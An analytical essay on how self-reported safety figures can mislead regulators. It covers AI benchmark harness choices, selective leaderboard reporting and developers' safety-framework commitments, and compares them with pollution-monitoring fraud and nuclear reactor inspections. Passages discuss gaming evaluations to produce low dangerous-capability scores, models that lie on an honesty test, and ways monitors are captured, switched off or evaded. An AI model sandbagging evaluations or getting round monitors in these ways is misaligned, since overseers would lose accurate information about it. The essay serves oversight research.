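To check a number, one has to look at how it was produced. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which built the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on its *Results* page. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

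The difference is in the harness, the software around a model that controls how it runs, including what it retains from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. At a low reasoning effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

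Each of these figures is correct for its own setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that the company trains and deploys its models with these memory features, so a test without them is unrepresentative. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standardised setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. Both positions are sensible, because finding out what a product can do requires a different test from ranking models.

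Selective reporting becomes a problem when a reader sees only one of the scores. OpenAI put 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch announcement. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, and ARC Prize's policy is to report the two setups separately. Yet its summary list gives only one figure per model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on the standard harness and 99.95% for GPT-6 on the adapted harness. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

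The same freedom would let a developer choose a harness that produces a low score on a dangerous-capability test. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the threshold were 80%, GPT-6 Astra would score far above it with one harness and well below it with the other. A regulator who receives a single score therefore needs to know which harness the developer used and whether it resembles the one customers get.

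A model's score depends on the definition of success as well as on the harness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

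If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass the stricter test only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual results were better because the errors clustered in certain questions. Even so, small differences between models grew on the stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

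The researchers work at Google and ranked its models alongside others, though OpenAI's models took the top two places. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so their results probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. This selection doesn't undermine the comparison between the two measures, since both use the same questions and answers. The stricter measure is usually more relevant for a safeguard.

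### Choosing which model to submit

Some developers have also published only their most favourable result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that it let a few developers test many versions privately and publish a score for only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

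To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. But with 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best score would be, on average, about 20 points above the model's true level. The researchers also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

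The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less convincing. The paper puts the benefit of testing multiple versions at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

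LMArena's other defence was that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that this reply doesn't address the main complaint, that a developer can enter dozens of versions and publish only the winner. The Decoder reports that LMArena also disputes that extra entries bring an automatic advantage. LMArena would have a good case if it scored each released model only on new votes, because luck in the private round would then not carry over to the published score. The developer would still know which version voters liked best, but that is closer to ordinary product testing.

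Singh and colleagues also found signs of a problem resembling training to the test. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The companies with the most entries in the Arena also collect the most Arena data.

The leaderboard measures popularity, not safety, but outsiders could at least count its entries. They can't do that for a developer's own safety tests.

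### Broken commitments and suspected falsehoods

The most serious allegations concern particular releases, and Gallagher describes three of them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with general wording about acceptable risk. Zhu found that xAI published no explanation for the change.

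OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the company's safety framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity, and critics say the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

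Google's case comes closest to a false statement. In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was false, but the evidence is circumstantial because giving a model more time to reason can also raise its score.

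None of these sources proves that a developer published a safety figure it knew to be false. The suspicion about Google's answer is unresolved and concerns a statement, not a safety figure. xAI appears to have broken a commitment and OpenAI may have done so, but neither case depends on a false score. Selective reporting is far more common. Examples include the single headline score on ARC-AGI-3, the private entries on Chatbot Arena and, depending on how strictly they are counted, between 118 and 252 of the 392 framework changes for which the developer published an account. Honest revision is also common. Developers clearly announced 140 of the 392 changes, including some unflattering ones, such as Meta's switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

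This is roughly what one would expect from reactive gamers, but the lack of proven falsehoods is only mildly reassuring because most of the evidence comes from documents the developers wrote and tests that outsiders can run. Neither is likely to reveal undercounted incidents or weak elicitation. To find those, someone would have to compare the report with the company's internal records, which requires the kind of access METR has had for a few of its reviews.

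## How often self-reports are wrong: evidence from pollution control

Nobody knows how often AI developers' incident counts or test results are wrong. Researchers know much more about errors in pollution reports, because smoke and waste water leave the factory and others can measure them. Economists have checked reports this way in India, China and the United States. In the worst case, about a third of the readings reported as within the legal limit were above it, while in the best cases researchers found no sign of manipulation. The conditions that explain this difference are a better guide to AI reports than any average error rate.

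### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The state's High Court created the system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. The system had strict safeguards on paper, although each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

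Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test this arrangement in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and left the system unchanged for 240. Near the end of the second year, staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of these 240 plants and measured the same pollutants at the same points as the auditors. The table compares the two sets of results for particulate matter (fine dust and soot) from boiler chimneys.

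| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Independent backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below the limit | 20% | 22% |

Across all eight pollutants, 56% of readings were within the limit in the backchecks, but auditors reported nearly 85%. Auditors therefore reported about 29% of all readings as passes when they were violations. These false passes made up about two-thirds of all violations (29/44) and about a third of all reported passes (29/85). Both shares would be higher if auditors also sometimes reported compliant readings as violations.

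Poor equipment can't explain this pattern, because auditors and backcheckers used the same technology and procedures. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, much as the altered ambulance times clustered at eight minutes. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which makes sense if auditors who hadn't measured anything wrote down a number just under the limit.

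The 29% figure has some weaknesses as a base rate. The researchers chose many of the backchecked plants because their auditors also worked in the reformed system described below, so the sample was not random. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have cleaned up for the day, in which case some of the low readings were accurate. Around 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year. The plants were also all small and medium-sized factories, mostly in textiles, in a single Indian state.

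### What changed when the plant lost control of the audit

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

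False passes fell by about 80%. By the same calculation as before, a reported pass at these plants had about an 8% chance of being false, compared with 34% under the old system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to. Their honesty therefore depended on who was paying and checking them, as one would expect of reactive gamers. Some false reporting continued after the reform, as auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the backchecks found only 14% there.

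More accurate reports also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on several very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

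The experiment can't show which part of the reform produced the effect, since every reformed plant got the whole package. The best clue is that reported pollution at those plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when payment for accuracy began, but this comparison was not randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because plants could still hire auditors known for leniency if backchecks were the only change, and could still make side payments if the only change was a higher fee.

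### How Chinese cities won over monitors they had not chosen

The Chinese government evaluates city leaders partly on air quality, and until recently the cities also ran the monitors. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, studied the switch to automatic monitoring, which took place on different days in different cities. Reported concentrations of PM10, a common measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (1 − 1/1.35). Weather and local industry are unlikely to explain a sudden, lasting jump on the day of automation. But we can't tell from the jump alone how much of the earlier gap came from altered data and how much from poor manual measurement. People took the new figures seriously enough to search online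 more often for face masks and air filters.

Automation did not stop officials from interfering with the equipment, for example by spraying water near the sensors. So in 2016 the central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms that it selected and paid. This arrangement looks much like the Gujarat reform, but without the systematic backchecks.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that many cities got around the reform by giving their assigned monitoring firm other business. The probability that a city had awarded such a contract to its monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution but satellites detected no change, and the authorities took fewer enforcement actions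 against polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities with such contracts.

These results are less certain than those from Gujarat, because nobody assigned the contracts at random and the satellites are an imperfect check. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, points out that a city could move pollution a few kilometres away from a station. The station would correctly record cleaner air, while a satellite that averages over 10 kilometres would register no change. A city may also hire the firm simply because it already works there. The contracts are also small compared with what the firm would lose if the central government caught it cheating.

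Still, some collusion did occur. Yang describes a 2018 case in the city of Linfen, where people blocked the monitors' air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and pointed electric fans at them, lowering the readings by 30–50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm, and a former director of the environmental bureau was sentenced to two years in prison.

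Paying monitors centrally therefore protects their independence only if the company they monitor has nothing else to offer them. If a government assigned an evaluator to an AI developer, the evaluator could likewise hope to sell the developer consulting or testing services later.

### Reports under a stricter limit

Misreporting also depends on how hard a limit is to meet. In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants, by much more in heavily polluted and populous areas than elsewhere. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) uses hourly data from monitors in the chimneys of 256 plants in four provinces. It compares these data with satellite readings for 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. The table gives the estimated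 changes after the deadline, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| | Less polluted areas | Heavily polluted, populous areas |
|---|---|---|
| Limit before and after (mg/m³) | 400 to 200 | 400 to 50 |
| Change in the plants' own data | −28% | −40% |
| Change in satellite readings | −19% | no detectable change |

In the less polluted areas, the plants seem to have reported their emissions largely honestly. A satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so its readings should fall by less than the plant's own. When the researchers kept only the most isolated plants, which are easier to see from space, the satellite readings and the plants' figures fell by almost the same amount, about 24%.

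Plants in the areas with the strictest limit reported a larger fall in pollution than plants elsewhere, but satellites detected no fall there. Karplus and colleagues consider manipulation plausible. After gaps in their data averaging 19 days, plants in these areas reported much better compliance, and the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. But a plant could also have shifted production to boilers without monitors, which would make its total misleading even if every number it reported was correct.

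The sample for the strict areas is very small, with 190 monthly observations, which implies only seven or eight plants. Even so, the margin of error on the satellite estimate rules out a fall of more than about 18%. The satellite readings should have fallen by about 28% if the two measures had moved together as they did in the less polluted areas. The discrepancy is therefore probably real, but the sample has too few plants to generalise from safely.

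In the same data, plants in the strict areas reported meeting the new limit only about half of the time after the deadline. Companies that falsified everything would probably not have reported so many violations. Some plants may have falsified their data while others admitted that they could not comply, and an average over all plants would not show this difference.

### Accurate readings on chosen days

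Monitors that work perfectly can still give a regulator misleading data. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particulate pollution only once every six days, on dates it publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days at 1,193 such sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, on average. The gap was over 7% in counties whose readings in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual standard, and there was no gap in counties whose readings had been far below it. If a county breaks the standard, its factories face stricter permits and the local government can lose federal money for roads.

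Zou's checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day schedule but had no legal standard attached. When a six-day site closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had previously been monitored.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. They were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitors were running. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which can account for only a small part of the gap. The satellite data don't show who cut pollution on the other monitored days.

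Nobody had to falsify anything to produce this result, so checking the reported numbers against the monitors' records would have found no discrepancy. Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs that some of these sites were gamed too. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily measurement cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. Car makers exploited predictable tests more deliberately, by designing engines that ran cleaner in the laboratory.

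Another tactic is to switch the monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a statistical method for finding monitors that miss more readings when officials expect bad air. The researchers tried it on a monitor in Jersey City that someone was suspected of deliberately shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam. That monitor collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The practice therefore exists in the United States but doesn't appear to be the norm. Readers of AI developers' reports have the same reason to ask about missing results as well as published ones. If a developer's monitoring was down during the weeks when its agents misbehaved most, its incident count would be accurate for the days it covered but would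 make the agents look safer than they were.

### Falsified numbers and bad estimates

*Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) uses "misreporting" both for lying about a known figure and for getting it wrong because there was no good way to measure it. Using one term for both is convenient for statistics but unhelpful for a regulator, because penalties deter lying but don't improve an honest company's measurements.

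Companies report to the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA database, how many pounds of listed chemicals each of their facilities released. Each facility's own employees calculate the figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always come with similar reductions in the air.

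Marchi and Hamilton also tested the data with Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. The expected share of numbers that begin with digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Companies' reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow this pattern. Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these chemicals. The test gives no evidence of intent, however, because an honest guess of "about 500 pounds" every year disturbs the digits just as much as a figure invented to hide a larger release.

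Estimates can be very wrong even when there is no proof of fraud. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, excerpted on the website beSpacific, describes a steel-industry plant near Pittsburgh where monitors found a potent carcinogen at more than 30 times the estimated level. At a chemical facility in Louisiana, the level of another toxic chemical was 156 times the estimate. Of 20 plants that had to install temporary monitors, half would have violated the standards that the EPA later set. Regulators probably picked plants that already worried them, so the share across the whole industry is probably lower. Still, the errors at the Pittsburgh and Louisiana plants are far larger than the 30–50% that the Linfen officials achieved by tampering, so regulators who look only for fraud could miss the biggest errors.

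Better rules can improve self-reported figures. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used Benford's law to examine reports from before and after the EPA changed its oversight of lead emissions in 2001, and found that their accuracy improved significantly. However, a closer fit to Benford's law is only indirect evidence that the figures were more accurate.

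An outsider can tell the two kinds of error apart by checking whether the errors change when the incentives change but the method stays the same. A bad instrument gives the same wrong reading whoever pays for it. In Gujarat the errors shrank when the payer changed, so they can't have been mainly technical. An outsider can also check the direction of the errors, because innocent ones should sometimes make a company look worse than it is. This second test is weaker, since a company has little reason to replace a poor method that happens to make it look good. Similarly, an AI developer has little reason to improve weak elicitation that makes its model look safer.

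### How far the results carry over to AI

These percentages don't apply to AI developers. Textile plants in Gujarat didn't rely on a reputation for safety to sell their products, and researchers tend to study places where they already suspect a problem. AI developers are more exposed to public criticism and can make themselves look good without inventing numbers, so their reports probably contain fewer fabricated figures than the Gujarat audits.

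The effect of who selects and pays the checker should carry over well to AI, because it depends on ordinary commercial motives. The Gujarat auditors were professionally qualified, had formal rules to follow and could lose their certification, yet they failed to report most violations. A developer's statement that an outside firm tested its model should therefore count for little until readers know who chose the firm, who paid it and what else it sells to the developer.

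Remeasurement is harder to apply to AI. The Gujarat colleges could resample the same chimney within days, and satellites can measure pollution from Chinese power plants whether or not the owners agree. Outsiders can do something similar with a released model, for instance by repeating a published jailbreak test, provided that the developer has not changed the model or its safeguards since. They cannot do this for incidents inside the company. For those, an AI regulator today is in roughly the same position as the Gujarat regulator before the backchecks, when all sides agreed that the reports were unreliable but nobody knew how far off they were.

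US counties cut pollution for the monitors when they were close to violating the standard, and Chinese plants' reports diverged from satellite readings where the new limit was hardest to meet. An AI regulator with a limited budget for checks could therefore check a random sample of all reports and add extra checks for models that score just below a threshold, or whose developer has just become subject to a stricter one. The random sample is needed because a company that knew which scores attract extra checks could aim for a slightly lower one. In Gujarat, a one-in-five chance of an unannounced backcheck was enough when combined with the other reforms.

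Accurate reports, like the English health targets, are unlikely to have much effect unless bad results bring consequences. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the plants in the sample. The plants therefore had good reason to expect penalties if a truthful report showed very high pollution, and the worst polluters reduced their pollution.

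## Checking reported figures against records: the reactor inspections

In Gujarat, independent engineers checked an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. An inspector can't repeat an emergency shutdown, so the NRC checked its licensees' figures against plant records. It did this every year at every US reactor until 2026, when it made the check optional. The inspections cost little and found few problems. It is unclear whether this was because licensees would have reported honestly anyway, because the checks kept them honest, or because the checks were too light to catch much.

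### How an inspector checked the figures

Inspectors followed Procedure 71151, whose last working version is NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024). Licensees submit their indicator data voluntarily, but a federal rule requires anything they submit to be complete and accurate. Once a year, inspectors sampled the data the licensee had reported since the last check and traced each indicator back to its source records. If the site or the indicator was new, inspectors verified all the data.

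Scrams were the simplest case. Licensees describe them in separate event reports to the NRC, so the inspector compared the number of scrams in those reports with the number used in the indicator. The indicator is a rate, so the inspector also verified the critical hours, the hours in which the reactor sustained a chain reaction. A separate indicator counts scrams with complications, such as a loss of power to emergency equipment, and for this the inspector also read the operating logs.

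For the other indicators, inspectors used the record closest to the event. They looked for equipment failures in the corrective-action programme, the system in which staff log problems and track repairs. They compared the reported leak rate of the reactor's cooling system with the daily measurements, and used attendance lists to check the reported share of emergency staff who had taken part in drills. For radiation exposure, they picked at least ten doses above 100 millirem from the records of workers leaving the controlled area and checked whether each was within the limits of the worker's permit.

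Most of these records belong to the licensee. Comparing the indicator with the corrective-action records would not reveal a failure that staff had left out of both. The NRC therefore advised inspectors to keep their own list of failures they found during the year and use it when checking the backup safety systems. Scrams are much harder to leave out because a large power plant that suddenly stops producing electricity leaves traces elsewhere. Two records can also agree but be wrong if they rely on a bad measurement, so inspectors could choose to watch staff take a coolant sample or measure a leak.

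At a site with two reactors, these checks required at least 27 samples a year, which the NRC estimated would take 25 to 31 hours in total, or about an hour per sample. That was less than 2% of the roughly 2,012 hours a year that the full programme of baseline inspections took at such a site.

### One missing scram

The definitions and formulas come from NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, is the industry's trade association, and the NRC accepts its guideline as the basis for reporting. The scram indicator covers the previous four quarters:

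rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / critical hours

Seven thousand hours is a year of operation at about 80% availability. A rate above 3.0 is white, above 6.0 is yellow and above 25.0 is red.

If a reactor has four unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours, its correct rate is 3.5 per 7,000 critical hours (4 × 7,000 / 8,000), which is white. If the licensee leaves out one scram, the reported rate falls to 2.6 and the indicator stays green. The licensee then avoids a supplemental inspection, but an inspector with the event reports could find the missing scram in minutes.

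An error in the hours can have the same effect near the threshold. Three scrams in 6,800 hours give a rate of 3.1, which is white. If the licensee reports 7,000 hours, the rate is exactly 3.0, which is green. An overstatement of 3% is enough to change the color, and it would be much harder to notice than a missing scram.

The definition leaves some room for argument. A scram doesn't count if it was an intended part of a test, or if operators started it at 35% power or less to complete a planned shutdown under normal procedures. Shutdowns in anticipation of a tornado or a range fire don't count either. When a licensee and the NRC can't agree on how to apply the guideline, they take the question to a joint working group of the NRC and the industry, and the answer becomes part of the guideline. The group decided that a scram at the Wolf Creek plant counted as complicated and that one at the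 Robinson plant did not.

Complicated scrams still lead to more of these questions than any other indicator, according to a draft paper by NEI (2026). The NRC's list also includes a 2021 question about a "one-time exemption" for scrams connected with a turbine-control upgrade at the Grand Gulf plant. Licensees clearly do try to keep events out of the count, but they have to argue for it to the regulator, which posts the approved answers on its public website. An AI developer can reclassify incidents as "anomalies" on its own, without telling anyone.

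### Figures that rest on estimates

Five of the seventeen indicators measure whether backup systems, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps, would work when needed. These figures depend partly on how often each component fails on a demand, the guideline's term for an occasion when the component has to start or open. The licensee may count the demands or estimate them. If a pump failed twice in 50 demands but the licensee estimated 100, its failure rate would appear to be 2% instead of 4%, even though both failures were reported. The real index uses a more complicated formula, but the NRC warned inspectors that overestimates could distort it. Inspectors judged whether the estimates were reasonable by comparing them with test results and operating records.

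The index also weights each failure by how much the component matters in the licensee's own computer model of accident risk. The NRC advised inspectors to consider checking a sample of the weights that had changed by more than 25% and to confirm the reasons for the changes, but the procedure did not cover the model's quality. The licensee also sets the number of hours a system normally spends out of service for planned maintenance. Inspectors reviewed the rare changes to this baseline.

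An inspector can prove that a licensee omitted a scram, but can usually only judge whether an estimate is reasonable. AI developers' reports contain both counts and estimates. A regulator could check a developer's count of incidents against its logs, much as an inspector checks a count of scrams. A dangerous-capability score is more like the index for backup systems, because it depends on choices about elicitation that aren't visible in the final number.

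### What happens after a major discrepancy

A discrepancy is a difference between what the licensee should have reported and what it did report. If correcting it doesn't change the indicator's colour, the licensee can do so in the next quarterly report. The missing scram is a major discrepancy because correcting it turns a green indicator white, so the licensee should send a correction as soon as practical, without waiting for the end of the quarter. The inspector verifies the correction and tells the NRC's regional managers, who decide whether to do more.

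If the licensee doesn't resolve the problem, or the error suggests a weakness in how it collects data, the NRC can use a second procedure, 71150, currently published as *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (NRC, 2026). The procedure also applies to licensees that repeatedly fail to fix errors over four quarters or stop reporting.

The NRC first sends the licensee a letter. It also replaces the indicator's colour on its public website with grey and a "D" for discrepant. Inspectors then collect the data themselves where they can, from event reports, operating logs and earlier inspection reports, and may have to review every relevant record. If this isn't feasible, the NRC adds inspections of the same area of safety so that it needn't rely on the figure. The licensee has to find the root cause and correct it. Once the NRC has verified that the licensee can report accurately,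 it sends a second letter and restores the colour. In the example, the indicator would return as white, with a value of 3.5.

The NRC controls the indicator until that second letter. The public can see from the grey "D" that a figure is unreliable before anyone has worked out the right one. Readers of a system card get no such warning unless the developer adds one. For example, OpenAI's original HealthBench results for Astra stood until the company corrected them.

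### What the NRC changed in 2026

In February 2026, the NRC's staff recommended ending the yearly checks as part of a wider plan to reduce inspections. They wrote that the checks had produced "very few" violations or findings since 2000, mostly about how licensees validated and reported data. Very few of these had moved a plant to a different column of the Action Matrix, the table the NRC uses to decide its response. Inspectors had also told the staff that the procedure took more time than its importance for safety justified.

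The Commission approved the wider plan on 25 March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Besides the evidence about accuracy, NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites a 2024 law and a presidential order as reasons for the cuts. The order directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026), issued on 1 September, keeps Procedure 71151 for reference only and makes the checks optional. Some of the procedure's content remains in other inspections, as the table shows.

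| What inspectors check | Until 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Scrams, power changes, backup systems, coolant | A required sample of every indicator, every year | An optional check, mainly when an event may have affected the data |
| Emergency, radiation and security indicators | A required sample of every indicator, every year | A check during inspections of the same subject |
| A figure that looks doubtful | The yearly check, then Procedure 71150 if needed | An optional in-depth review, then Procedure 71150 if needed |

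The first row is based on NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), a chapter on the resident inspectors' daily work. If a reactor unexpectedly reduces its power by more than 20%, for instance, the inspector may verify that the licensee counted the event. Inspectors don't have to document this daily work in an inspection report. The in-depth review comes from NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), under which inspectors examine seven to nine selected issues at each site every year. They "may elect" to use one of these reviews to verify indicator data if they doubt it. The Commission also kept a team inspection of corrective-action programmes, which might reveal an unreported failure. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*, two inspectors instead of four will carry it out every three years.

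Under the new arrangement, inspectors should still catch an unreported scram, because the resident inspector will know that the reactor shut down. They are much less likely to catch an overestimate of how often a pump had to start, since no event would prompt them to look. Such estimates are now the figures most likely to go unchecked, even though they needed routine checks more than the scram counts did.

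More also depends on the resident inspectors. The NRC reported in its yearly self-assessment that seven of their offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although staffing was better than in earlier years. In a vote the NRC published, one commissioner approved the changes to the residents' work but warned that "the devil will be in the details".

### Honest reports or effective checks

The staff's case for ending the checks is strongest if licensees would have reported honestly without them, and there are good reasons to think many would have. The event reports and the resident inspectors made omissions risky even without the yearly check. Licensees also had little to gain from omissions, since a white indicator usually leads only to one more inspection. Most of the violations seem to have been the kind of reporting mistakes an honest company makes.

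But successful checks would also keep violations rare. In the Gujarat experiment, false passes became much rarer after reforms that included random backchecks. A regulator who saw only the reformed plants might have concluded that the auditors didn't need much checking.

We can't settle this from the record, because the NRC began the checks and the indicators together in April 2000, leaving no period of unchecked reporting for comparison. A later change may not help much either. The NRC halved the estimated hours for the procedure in 2016, but partly to match the time inspectors were already spending, so the amount of checking may hardly have changed.

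It is also unclear how many violations to expect. Misreporting can improve a licensee's colour only if its true result is beyond a threshold, which is rare. If a reactor averaged one scram every two years, and scrams occurred independently, it would have about a 0.18% chance of four or more in a given year. Among 95 such reactors, this would happen about once every six years. Even if every licensee in that position misreported, the NRC would find only a handful of cases in 25 years. The number of cases is therefore weak evidence of how licensees behave when they have something to hide.

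The NRC's *ROP Performance Metrics* (2000) called for the agency's regional offices to report every quarter how many discrepancies had crossed a threshold. The agency would also count corrections by licensees, and ask inspectors and licensees whether the indicators were encouraging bad decisions. These data could show whether errors tended to favour the licensee and whether they were more common near a threshold. The staff's explanation for ending the checks in 2026 gives no such figures, only the phrase "very few".

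The answer probably differs between indicators. For scrams, the first explanation is more convincing, because anyone with the event reports could have discovered an omission, and still can. For the backup systems, there isn't enough evidence for either explanation. An inspector with about an hour per sample could probably spot a missing failure but would have struggled to detect a modest, systematic overestimate of demands, so the absence of findings for these systems may mean only that the check was not thorough enough.

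The retirement gives the NRC a chance to find out. It could keep the old check at a random selection of sites for a few years, without telling licensees in advance which ones, and compare the errors with those from the years of routine checks. This would take only about 30 hours per two-reactor site. An AI regulator could avoid the problem by varying the amount of checking at random from the start.

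### Fourteen indicators that stayed green

The NRC's staff also found that every indicator that became worse than green between 2015 and 2024 involved a plant transient, a sudden change in the reactor's operation such as a scram or a rapid loss of power. They cited the fall in the number of indicators worse than green as one reason for the wider cut in inspections, and noted that the NRC would still inspect these transients individually.

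Three of the seventeen indicators count scrams and power changes. If the staff's statement refers to these three, the other fourteen stayed green at every reactor for ten years, or roughly 50,000 quarterly results. That would be remarkable, because the NRC generally set the line between green and white so that about 95% of plants would have been green in the historical data, according to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024).

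One explanation is that the plants really improved. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on the licensees' figures. Inspectors have issued about 70% fewer findings worse than green per year since 2015 than they did in 2000–2014. The staff attribute much of this fall to plant changes that made equipment failures less dangerous, although some of it came from a re-evaluation of the security thresholds.

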